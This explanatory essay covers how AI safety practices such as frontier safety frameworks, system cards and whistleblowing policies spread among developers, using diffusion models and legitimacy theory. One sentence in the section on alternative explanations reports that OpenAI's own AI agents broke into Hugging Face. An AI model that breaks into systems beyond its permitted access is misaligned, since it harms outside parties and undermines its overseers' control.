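# How AI safety practices spread to developers through press coverage, ratings and expert endorsement

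## Safety practices, the companies that adopt them and three outside influences

An AI safety practice is something a developer (a company that trains AI models) does repeatedly to find, reduce or disclose the risks of its systems. Many of these practices spread before any law required them. The first company to publish a policy on its models' dangerous capabilities did so in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Sociologists use "diffusion" for the spread of a practice among organisations and "legitimacy" for the shared belief that a practice is proper for a given kind of organisation. Press coverage, published ratings and expert endorsement may all contribute to both, though how much is hard to establish.

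### Four practices

*Dangerous-capability tests* measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm, such as launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon.

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as a set of "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could help novices make a weapon capable of severe harm, the developer commits to adding security, limits on use and monitoring.

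A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, is a document published with a model that reports its tests, limits and safeguards.

A *whistleblowing policy* sets out how staff can report a safety concern, who will investigate it and what protects them from retaliation. The campaign post *Call on AI Companies* points out that employees usually try internal channels first. A company with poor channels may therefore not learn of a problem until it has become a crisis.

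A recent case shows how the first two work together. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company believed that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The finding came from tests, but it had consequences only because OpenAI's framework already tied that level to stronger safeguards.

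The four practices differ in how much an outsider can see. Anyone can check within minutes whether a framework or a system card exists. Outsiders have much more trouble judging whether a company tested its model thoroughly, which gives journalists and raters a reason to concentrate on documents.

### Who adopts the practices, and who decides

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, receive most of the attention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), of which five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is European (Mistral).

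Smaller developers have also adopted frameworks, often in a lighter form. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to introduce a full system of dangerous-capability tests only once its models passed 50% accuracy on a public coding benchmark. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, presumes that one of its models is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already cleared. METR quotes both provisions. G42's makes a small company's safety practice depend on larger companies' testing.

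Developers of open models publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others can run and alter it. A company that instead keeps a model on its own servers can still restrict access when misuse appears. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards for open-weight models face fundamental limits, so an open developer cannot copy every safety practice of a closed one.

The Future of Life Institute told its graders that Chinese developers often follow draft rules and technical standards before these become binding, and that this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments. The lack of a safety framework is therefore weaker evidence of neglect at a Chinese company than at an American one. Seventeen companies in China did make voluntary pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

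Inside a company, a few executives usually make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees those decisions. It can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The policies that METR compared in December 2025 include several other arrangements. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, internal teams commented on test reports before the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Cohere's chief executive delegated the final decision to the chief scientist, while the South Korean company Naver reserved it for the board or its risk committee.

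The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, and its reviewers found no defined decision-making authority at xAI. Who holds this authority matters for outside influence, because a critic may persuade the staff who run the tests and write the system card without changing any release decisions.

### Adoption, implementation and retention

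Adoption is a developer's public or formal decision to follow a practice. Implementation means carrying out the practice in daily work, and retention means keeping it in place, including when it becomes burdensome.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has passed through all three. Anthropic adopted it in September 2023, the date METR's *Published company policies* gives for version 1.0, and implemented it through work on particular models. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

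The policy is still in force and had reached version 3.4 by 2026. But according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing that depends on what competitors do. The company kept the document but gave up one of its central promises, so retention has to be checked clause by clause. A pause pledge requires nothing until its condition arises, so a developer can withdraw it before anyone has seen it carried out.

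Decoupling is the gap between what an organisation has formally adopted and what it does. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing frameworks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not yet done so, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Neither had published one when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026.

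Unlike most gaps, that one is easy to see, because the promised item was a public document. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. No standardised external audit exists to check compliance, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and little public information is available.

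### Three influences and the audiences behind them

Press coverage makes a practice, or its absence, known to people who would never read a framework. A rating is a published grade, score or rank that an outside body gives to developers. An endorsement is an outside party's public statement that a practice, or the company following it, is good. For example, when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, several experts praised the company on social media for releasing the update voluntarily, although Fortune (2025) reported that people in the field disagreed about the changes.

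Press coverage, ratings and expert endorsement often arrive together. Seven experts graded the companies for the July 2026 index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) then reported the result to a general audience, opening with the weakened pledges and giving the grades further down. A researcher who treated the grade, the article and the experts' verdict as separate pressures would count one event three times.

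Raters can also approach companies directly. The Future of Life Institute sends developers a questionnaire, and Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in that winter's survey. But journalists and raters cannot compel developers to act, so their influence depends largely on audiences whose labour, money, permission or imitation matters to the developer.

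*Staff and recruits.* Employees can cite outside criticism in arguments with their managers, and some can also report violations through formal channels. Anthropic's policy allowed staff to report non-compliance anonymously, and OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a possible violation. Recruits may consider a company's safety reputation when they choose between offers.

Business customers that build on a developer's model take on some of its risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore presented the index's grades to its readers as a question about vendor governance. Customers can also seek their own evidence, and Cohere anticipates in its framework that some will run additional tests before launching a product.

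Investors would care about a poor safety grade if they thought it was a sign of future lawsuits, lost contracts or stricter regulation. This is plausible, but whether investors read safety grades this way remains an open question.

Legislators can legally require a practice that experts praise, as California did when it made large frontier developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers therefore have a reason to care about a practice's reputation well before a bill exists.

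Rival companies can read and copy from one another's documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculates that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Rivals can also lower standards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised framework clauses that relax a requirement when competitors do not apply similar ones.

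### What else could explain a new practice

If a newspaper criticises a developer in March and the developer publishes a new policy in April, the policy may still have another cause. The company may have planned it already, or may be responding to an incident, a coming law or a rival. OpenAI's safety policies include an example of each.

On 7 February 2025 OpenAI mentioned a "forthcoming update" to its Preparedness Framework, and it published the update on 15 April. Because the update was already planned, any critical article published between those dates would have preceded it but not prompted it.

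*An incident.* In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the same framework. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to an incident in which OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The article's summary linked it instead to Astra's approach to the critical cybersecurity threshold. Both events came before the rewrite, but the timing does not show which mattered more.

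*A coming law.* In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it said explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

Fortune reported that OpenAI's April 2025 update left room for the company to release a model that posed "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. In this case, competition explains a looser rule, not the stricter one that might be expected.

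These explanations partly overlap with outside influence. If press coverage helped pass a law and the law then led the company to adopt a practice, the coverage indirectly influenced the company.

Three kinds of evidence help to tell the explanations apart, and timing is the most accessible. A dated draft or an earlier announcement can show that a company planned a change before the article appeared. A change made soon after an article is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon each promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, and Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, so almost any revision will follow some grade within about six months, whatever caused it. Timing is more informative when a company acts outside its normal schedule or changes the specific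 detail a critic singled out.

The company's own account is another source, and rules now oblige some developers to give one. California requires a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice asks signatories for a changelog that explains how and why they made each update. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* thanks internal teams, external researchers and industry peers for their insights, but this reveals little about what prompted any particular change. Companies also have reasons to present a revision as their own learning, and campaigners have reasons to claim it as a victory. Internal records and testimony from former staff would be stronger evidence than the accounts of either group.

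Comparison with developers that nobody covered or rated could provide the strongest evidence, but that evidence is also the hardest to obtain. The Future of Life Institute selects companies to rate largely by the capability of their models. Those companies are also likely to attract the most press coverage, and laws aimed at large developers tend to apply to them. Rated and unrated companies therefore differ in many ways besides the grade.

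Comparing rated companies that received the same criticism may be more useful. *Call on AI Companies* reports that an earlier edition of the index faulted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral for having no public whistleblowing policy. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute counted only Anthropic among the four as having published one, while Google DeepMind had at most disclosed parts of its arrangements. Criticism alone cannot explain that difference. The law does not fully explain it either. California requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, which could explain a new channel at Anthropic more easily than the decision to publish the policy.

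## How a practice spreads from company to company

A developer may adopt a safety practice because an outsider urges it or because other developers already follow it. Diffusion researchers have tried for decades to separate these two influences, mostly in populations much larger than the AI industry. Their best-known text, *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) by the American sociologist Everett Rogers, brings together studies of how farmers, doctors and other groups adopted new things.

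### Rogers's S-curve and five attributes

In Rogers's account, an innovation usually spreads slowly at first, when only a few people have adopted it. It spreads faster as others see it in use, then slows again once few people are left to adopt it. On a graph, the total number of adopters over time forms a stretched S.

How quickly an innovation spreads depends partly on how potential adopters perceive five of its attributes. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) applies them to tetracycline, an antibiotic that American doctors took up quickly in the mid-1950s. Tetracycline caused fewer side effects than its rivals (relative advantage), suited doctors who were already enthusiastic about antibiotics (compatibility) and belonged to a familiar family of drugs (low complexity). A doctor could try it on a single patient (trialability) and soon see whether it had worked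 (observability).

Publishing a system card is fairly cheap and visible, while securing model weights against theft is costly and mostly hidden.

| Attribute | Publishing a system card | Securing model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Answers questions from customers, journalists and regulators | Makes theft less likely, but nobody notices a theft that did not happen |
| Compatibility | Resembles the technical reports that AI researchers already write | Restricts researchers' access to models, and makes little sense for models whose weights the company gives away |
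| Complexity | Mostly a matter of writing up test results | Involves hardware, networks, suppliers and staff |
| Trialability | A company can start with one model | Partial protection may achieve little, since a thief needs only one gap |
| Observability | Anyone can read it | Outsiders learn little unless it fails |

On these grounds system cards should spread faster, yet METR found a written promise to secure model weights in 11 of the 12 frameworks it compared in December 2025, all except Naver's. Only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A paragraph about security is as easy to produce and as visible as a system card, however difficult the security itself is. We therefore have to apply Rogers's attributes separately to the promise and to the work behind it.

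A practice can be easy to adopt and highly visible and still not spread. One example is the behaviour specification, a public document that sets out how a developer intends its model to act. Anthropic published one in May 2023. OpenAI followed in May 2024 and later released its text under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no detailed specification from the other seven companies it grades, although Meta had promised one. Perhaps those companies see little advantage in giving critics a standard to hold them to.

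Rogers also stressed opinion leaders, the members of a group whose example others tend to follow. Anthropic looks like one, since it published the first frontier safety framework. METR is what Rogers called a "change agent", an outsider who promotes a new practice. It introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023, before Anthropic piloted it that September. METR has since written example frameworks that other companies can consult, and it offers support to companies exploring a policy.

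A company may adopt a practice first simply because it has the closest contact with the people promoting it. Similarly, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that doctors whom many colleagues named as advisers had adopted a new drug early because they read more medical journals. After they accounted for how many journals a doctor received, the number of colleagues who named that doctor made no further difference to how early the doctor adopted the drug.

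AI companies exchange some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which firms or incidents were involved. Safety practices could spread between companies in the same way, without any public record.

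### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put the two influences into one equation:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

N is the number of adopters so far, m is the number who will eventually adopt, and dN/dt is the rate of new adoption. The term (m − N) is the number who will adopt but haven't yet, and (p + qN/m) is the rate at which each of them adopts. The coefficient p represents outside influence, such as press coverage, and stays constant however many have adopted. The coefficient q represents imitation, whose effect grows with N/m, the share that has already adopted.

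Suppose 20 companies will eventually adopt a practice, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, which are about the averages marketing researchers have found for new products. At the start there is nobody to imitate, so the model gives 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 new adopters a year. With nine adopters the rate is about 2.2 a year, close to its maximum. With 18 adopters imitation is strong, but only two companies remain, so the rate falls to about 0.7. This rise and fall in the rate produces the S-curve.

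Without imitation (q = 0), the total rises fastest at the beginning and then flattens. Researchers sometimes use the shape of the curve to infer why something spread. *Modeling diffusion of multiple innovations via multilevel diffusion curves*, which uses bribery in pop radio as its example, treats an S-curve as the sign of spread within a group and a curve that flattens from the start as the sign of an outside cause.

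For AI developers, p would cover press coverage, ratings and expert endorsement, along with incidents and new laws, so even a good estimate of p could not show how much each contributed. It is also hard to separate p from q. A newspaper article about a rival's new safety framework is press coverage, but if it leads other companies to copy the rival, the effect would appear in the model as imitation.

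The coefficient q also combines several effects. Van den Bulte and Lilien list reasons why one adopter may lead to another. People learn from earlier adopters, feel uncomfortable when peers they respect have moved ahead, or fear that a rival will gain an edge. Some innovations also become more useful as more people adopt them, as the telephone did. A safety framework could spread for any of these reasons. A company might learn from a rival's published text, worry about looking careless by comparison, or fear losing a customer to the rival. Common danger thresholds might also make companies' test results easier to compare.

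### Thresholds

The Bass model treats all non-adopters alike. In *Threshold Models of Collective Action* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of a group their own threshold, the number of others who must act before that member will. *Exposure Hazard and Survival Analysis of Diffusion on Social Networks* explains that network studies usually express this threshold as a share of the member's contacts.

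A company's threshold is the number of other companies that must publish a safety framework before it will. If five companies, A to E, have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, A publishes first. B then publishes because one company has, C publishes because two have, and so on until all five have published.

If B needed to see two adopters instead of one, and the other four companies were as willing as before, A would publish its framework and nobody would follow. An observer comparing the two industries would find five frameworks in the first and only one in the second, and might wrongly conclude that companies in the second cared far less about safety.

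The example also shows why the effect of outside pressure is hard to predict. If a poor rating brought B's threshold back down to one, four more companies would publish. If the same rating instead lowered E's threshold from four to three, no more companies would publish. In the first case, a researcher who measured only B's response would miss most of the rating's effect.

Developers occasionally state their thresholds openly. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call was conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time. None of the companies committed to go first, so in Granovetter's terms none had a threshold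 of zero, and wide support for a pause was not enough to start one.

### Frontier safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

Frontier safety frameworks are a real case to compare with these models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They did so under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

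Four more companies joined later. Based on a comparison of the original signatories with METR's list, they were Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The table shows when 12 of the 20 signatories first published a framework.

| First published | Company | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
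| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (as a draft) | 11 |
| By December 2025 | NVIDIA | 12 |

With m = 20, N = 3 and the average values used above, the Bass model gives (0.03 + 0.38 × 3/20) × 17, or about 1.5 new adopters a year. Under the model, going from three adopters to eleven would take about four years. The companies took nine months, a pace of nearly 11 new adopters a year. The model's peak rate with these values is 2.2 a year.

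Average values for ordinary products may be wrong for AI companies, which are few and watch each other closely. Raising either coefficient can make the model match the first nine months. If imitation alone makes up the difference, q has to be about 2.5, more than six times the average, and the model predicts about 18 frameworks by December 2025, against METR's count of 12. If outside influence makes up the difference instead, p has to be about 0.7, and the model predicts about 16. Both predictions are too high because a model with constant coefficients cannot produce a burst of adoption followed by an almost complete stop.

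A shared deadline can lead several companies to adopt a practice at about the same time. Two safety frameworks appeared soon after the Seoul summit, none in the following months, and six in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Companies that had signed the Seoul commitments could expect questions in Paris if they had no framework, and had less reason to hurry after the summit.

Two editions of METR's list show that little changed afterwards. The earlier edition has 11 published frameworks and seven signatories without one. It predates April 2025, when OpenAI replaced its original "beta" framework, which this edition still includes. The later edition has 12 frameworks because NVIDIA had published one. The other six signatories still had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.

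The deadline does not explain the timing of every framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the commitments existed, and Magic and Naver published theirs well before the Paris summit. Imitation may also have influenced companies' earlier decisions about whether to sign, or what they chose to write, but the burst of publications in February 2025 is poor evidence of imitation.

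#### The count in late 2026

The signatories show no sign of a second wave. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no framework in June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute does not grade the other four companies that were missing from METR's list. METR's *Featured Research* page still referred to 12 published policies in September 2026, but it was describing the earlier comparison, so this is weak evidence that the total had not changed.

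The total also depends on who is counting. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. The following month METR listed Z.ai as having no framework, and the institute's 2026 edition agrees with METR. METR (2025) noted in its March edition that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. It counts neither, because IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covers on-device AI. A more generous count could therefore have reached 14 or 15 in late 2025.

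Counting published documents may also miss companies that report privately to a regulator. The European Union's code of practice asks for "safety and security frameworks" and for model reports that are "basically system cards", according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Companies give these reports to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have a framework that the public has not seen.

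The Future of Life Institute links approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU to fuller or updated frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies already had frameworks, so the number of adopters did not change, and the later versions weakened some earlier promises.

### Why a curve cannot prove imitation

Even a perfect S-curve would not have shown why the practice spread. Companies may differ in how ready they are to adopt a practice, so a steadily growing pressure would lead them to adopt it at different times. If most are moderately ready, the number of adopters will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even if no company copies another. Van den Bulte and Lilien give the example of a product whose price falls steadily. If the amounts that buyers are willing to pay follow a bell curve, sales trace an S.

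Granovetter illustrated the wider problem with an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When it starts to rain, people in a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time. Someone who saw only the umbrellas might think each person was copying the last.

According to Van den Bulte and Lilien, researchers made this mistake in one of the most influential studies of diffusion. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed the spread of tetracycline among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities. They used prescription records to date each doctor's first use of the drug, and asked doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussion. The study became a standard demonstration of social contagion, in which people adopt something because of contact with others who have.

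Van den Bulte and Lilien first looked at how the drug had reached the market. Lederle, which launched it in November 1953, sent 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. It also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent sales representatives to doctors' offices. When the original researchers asked doctors where they had first heard of the drug, 52% named a sales representative and 10% a colleague.

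They then added advertising to the statistical analysis. Their model estimated the probability that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start in a given month. It accounted for the doctor's age, position, reading habits and attitude to science, and for how many of the doctor's contacts had already adopted the drug. They measured marketing by counting the pages of advertising in three widely read medical magazines, and assumed that the effect of each month's pages faded by 25% a month.

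Without the advertising data, contagion appeared on all four measures. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor whose contacts had all adopted as for a doctor with no contacts who had adopted. When the analysis included that data, none of the four contagion effects was statistically significant, while Lederle's marketing had a clear effect. A model without contagion fitted the data about equally well.

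Lederle's accumulated advertising and the share of doctors who had adopted rose together for much of the period. An analysis that includes only the adopters therefore attributes any effect of the advertising to them.

The doctors may still have influenced one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien had no data on sales visits, and their measure of advertising varied by month but not by doctor. They also acknowledge that marketing might mainly make doctors aware of a drug, while colleagues help persuade them to adopt it. If so, a model that treats adoption as a single step could fail to detect a real but weaker influence from colleagues.

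Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how much contagion remains. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, had already found that contagion was not the dominant factor in tetracycline's spread. A later re-analysis of the same doctors accounted for conditions shared by everyone in a given city and month. It concluded that the marketing result was misleading and that doctors' networks did matter. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* studied doctors in Manhattan and found effects of both marketing and contagion. The contagion effect remained after the study controlled for time, individual salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. Imitation can therefore be real, but it is easy to exaggerate if an analysis leaves out influences that everyone was exposed to.

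The Paris deadline played the same role for safety frameworks as Lederle's advertising did for tetracycline. It reached all the signatories at once, while the number of earlier adopters was also rising. Van den Bulte and Lilien could analyse 105 adoptions over 17 months, but the AI industry has had only 12, half of them in a single month. With so few cases, a statistical model is unlikely to separate the effect of imitation from that of the deadline.

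The wording of the documents may be more informative. When Chinese companies made their own safety commitments in December 2024, only one, Zhipu, had signed the commitments made at the Seoul summit. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation, found strong similarities between the two texts. In both, companies promise to look for severe threats through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm), to be open about what models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Two groups of companies responding to the same risks could have arrived at similar promises independently, but the similar language makes borrowing more likely. The companies may have chosen to borrow, or the industry alliance that organised the Chinese pledge may have done so for them.

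## How acceptance of a practice is defined and measured

Legitimacy is a shared belief that a practice is proper, so researchers have to infer it from things they can count, such as approvals by regulators, the tone of newspaper articles, survey answers and signatures on a statement. Chinese companies, for example, promised safety measures in words close to those of the Seoul commitments. The similar wording suggested that the companies had borrowed from the commitments, but it was much weaker evidence that they, or anyone else, thought the measures proper.

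### Three grounds for accepting a practice

In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) sorted legitimacy by an audience's reasons for granting it. *Pragmatic* legitimacy rests on the audience's own interests. For example, a bank that wants to build a customer-service tool on an AI model may approve of system cards because they help its staff judge the risks.

A practice has *moral* legitimacy when people judge it to be right. Someone who will never work for a developer may still approve of whistleblowing policies because they think employees who report a danger deserve protection.

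A practice has *cognitive* legitimacy when people understand it and take it for granted. If a team preparing a launch schedules a system card without discussing whether to publish one, the system card has cognitive legitimacy within that team.

The grounds matter because a practice can lose one and keep the others. The bank might lose interest in system cards if they delayed a product it needed, but someone who thinks secrecy is wrong would still want them. Cognitive legitimacy is probably the hardest kind to lose, but it is also the hardest to detect because people rarely comment on what they take for granted.

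Suchman's general definition covered actions that people perceive or assume to be "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs they share. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, reports that many researchers have since dropped "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation. Deephouse and Carter (2005) distinguish legitimacy, which is social acceptance that comes from meeting norms and expectations, from reputation, which involves comparing organisations with one another. Whether a developer has a frontier safety framework at all is mostly a question of legitimacy, while whether that framework is better than Google DeepMind's is a question of reputation. A company could therefore come last in a ranking even if all its practices are acceptable.

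Acceptance also has degrees, and Deephouse and colleagues propose four states: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. "Accepted" means that an audience takes something for granted, and "proper" means that the audience has examined and approved it. Their example is an old food company that shoppers never think about but government inspectors check regularly. The company is accepted among shoppers and proper among inspectors, and its standing with the inspectors is less secure because they keep checking it.

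Dangerous-capability tests seem appropriate to most specialists who have considered them. Clauses that let a company relax a safeguard when its competitors lack it are debated, because several companies have written such clauses and outside reviewers have criticised them.

People can judge a practice differently from the company that uses it. Someone may favour outside testing of AI models but distrust a company that arranges it, or admire a company without ever having thought about testing. Approval of a company is therefore a poor measure of approval of its practices, and the reverse is also true.

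### Three pressures towards similarity

Suchman's categories describe why an audience approves, but not why organisations end up with the same practices. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, reprinted from a 1983 article) addresses that second question. It observes that organisations in an established field become more alike even as the people running them try to change them. It calls this growing similarity "isomorphism" and attributes it to three pressures.

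*Coercive* pressure comes from political influence and from bodies that an organisation depends on. California's requirement that large frontier developers publish a safety framework is a direct example. The deadline set at the Seoul summit was a milder one.

*Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads an organisation to copy one that appears to know what to do. Nobody has settled how much help with biology makes a model too dangerous to release, so a company drafting its first framework has good reason to start from a rival's thresholds. G42 goes further and relies on evaluators' clearance of an outside model as well as on its own tests.

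*Normative* pressure comes from professions. Safety researchers read the same papers and may carry a shared idea of competent testing from one employer to the next. An engineer who learned to run dangerous-capability tests at one developer may later join another and regard a launch without those tests as bad work.

Companies under different pressures can publish the same document while holding very different beliefs about it. A company may publish a framework because the law requires it, even if nobody there thinks the framework is useful. The number of adopters is therefore a poor measure of legitimacy unless researchers can separate required adoption from voluntary adoption.

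### How city governments adopted civil-service reform

Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, found a setting that allowed this separation. Between 1880 and 1935, American cities adopted civil-service reform, a set of rules for public employment that reformers promoted largely as a cure for corruption. Hardly any city had such rules in the late nineteenth century, but by the 1930s they were very common.

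Tolbert and Zucker compared 74 cities in three states that required civil service reform with 93 cities chosen at random from places that left the choice to each city. The reform spread quickly where the state required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and the reasons for adopting it changed over time.

Tolbert and Zucker looked for city characteristics that indicated a local need for reform, such as a large population and high numbers of immigrants and illiterate residents. Among cities that were free to choose, these characteristics predicted which ones adopted the reform until roughly 1915, then gradually stopped predicting adoption. The researchers concluded that the early cities had problems to solve, while later ones adopted the reform because a proper city government was by then expected to have it.

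The conclusion is plausible, but Tolbert and Zucker inferred the change in belief from a statistical relationship that weakened over time, and other changes could have weakened it too. Once the cities with the worst problems had reformed, the rest may have differed less in how much they needed reform, so population or literacy would have predicted reform less well. Reform may also have become easier once a city could copy its neighbour's rules, so that even a small need justified it. Letters and council minutes in which officials gave their reasons would help decide between these explanations.

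Frontier safety frameworks show a similar pattern on a very small scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs first. They were training some of the most capable models, so they had their own reasons to define danger thresholds. Magic and G42 came later with lighter requirements, which suggests that neither saw an immediate danger in its own systems. But both had also signed the Seoul commitments, so their frameworks could reflect a promise to governments as easily as a belief that every serious developer should have one.

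### What regulators and newspapers can reveal about banks

Inferring legitimacy from the pattern of adoption leaves out the people who are supposed to grant it. In *Does Isomorphism Legitimate?* (1996), the management researcher David Deephouse measured the legitimacy of commercial banks by the endorsement they received from two such groups, bank regulators and the media. He wanted to know whether a bank gained legitimacy by resembling other banks, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory implies.

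A more conventional strategy appeared to give a bank more legitimacy with both regulators and journalists. The relationship remained when Deephouse accounted for each bank's age, size and performance. Controlling for performance is important because regulators and journalists might have approved of conventional banks simply for being more profitable.

If resemblance itself brings approval, an AI developer could gain legitimacy by publishing a safety framework like everyone else's, whether or not it reduces risk. Deephouse's result concerns business strategies in a mature and closely supervised industry, so the effect may be weaker among AI developers, but it is still a reason not to treat approval as proof that a practice works.

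A bank regulator also risks much more than a newspaper does by approving of a bank, because it has access to the bank's books and may have to answer for its approval if the bank later fails. AI researchers mostly lack regulatory approval as a measure, because no regulator examines every frontier developer the way supervisors examine banks. Press coverage is much easier to obtain, so it is tempting to rely on it.

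*Media Reputation as a Strategic Resource* (Deephouse, 2000), a later bank study, shows in more detail how to quantify press coverage. It examined 121 banks in the Minneapolis and Saint Paul metropolitan area from 1988 to 1992. Deephouse collected 1,277 articles from the area's two main daily newspapers. Because many articles mentioned several banks, he counted each evaluation of one bank in one article as a separate item, for a total of 2,071. He rated each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral.

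An item was favourable if someone praised the bank, or if it linked the bank to something that earlier research associated with a good reputation, such as an award or a charitable donation. Criticism or legal charges made an item unfavourable. An item was neutral if it reported ordinary business, such as lending, without evaluating it, or if it balanced praise against criticism.

Banks with more favourable coverage earned somewhat higher returns than their local competitors, after Deephouse accounted for the previous year's returns, market share and types of lending. Adding press tone raised the share of variation that his model explained only slightly, from about 37% to 39%, and he advised readers to treat this statistic with caution.

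The rating rules would be a poor measure of support for a developer's safety practices, because unrelated good news can raise the total. A bank could improve its score by giving money to a local school, without changing how it lent. Similarly, a developer could earn favourable items with a medical discovery or a donation of computing power. A study could avoid this problem by rating what each article reports about a particular practice. This takes care, because one article can contain several verdicts. For example, Fortune's report on OpenAI's revised framework in April 2025 contains a favourable item about disclosure and a mixed one about the new rules.

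Deephouse used press coverage to measure legitimacy in 1996 and reputation in 2000. He had reasons for each choice, but a favourable article does not show whether its writer considers a bank acceptable or better than its rivals. A study's rating rules have to make that distinction.

### The Janis-Fadner coefficient of press tone

To combine the ratings into one score for each bank and year, Deephouse used a formula from wartime propaganda research. Janis and Fadner (1943), in *A Coefficient of Imbalance for Content Analysis*, developed it at the United States Department of Justice. In the version Deephouse used, f is the number of favourable items, u the number of unfavourable items and t the total, including neutral ones:

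- (f² − fu)/t² when f is greater than u
- (fu − u²)/t² when u is greater than f
- 0 when they are equal

The score runs from −1, when every item is unfavourable, to 1, when every item is favourable.

Suppose a year's coverage of outside model testing includes 12 favourable, 4 unfavourable and 4 neutral items, 20 in total. The score is (12² − 12 × 4)/20² = (144 − 48)/400 = 0.24. With 4 favourable and 12 unfavourable items instead, the score would be −0.24.

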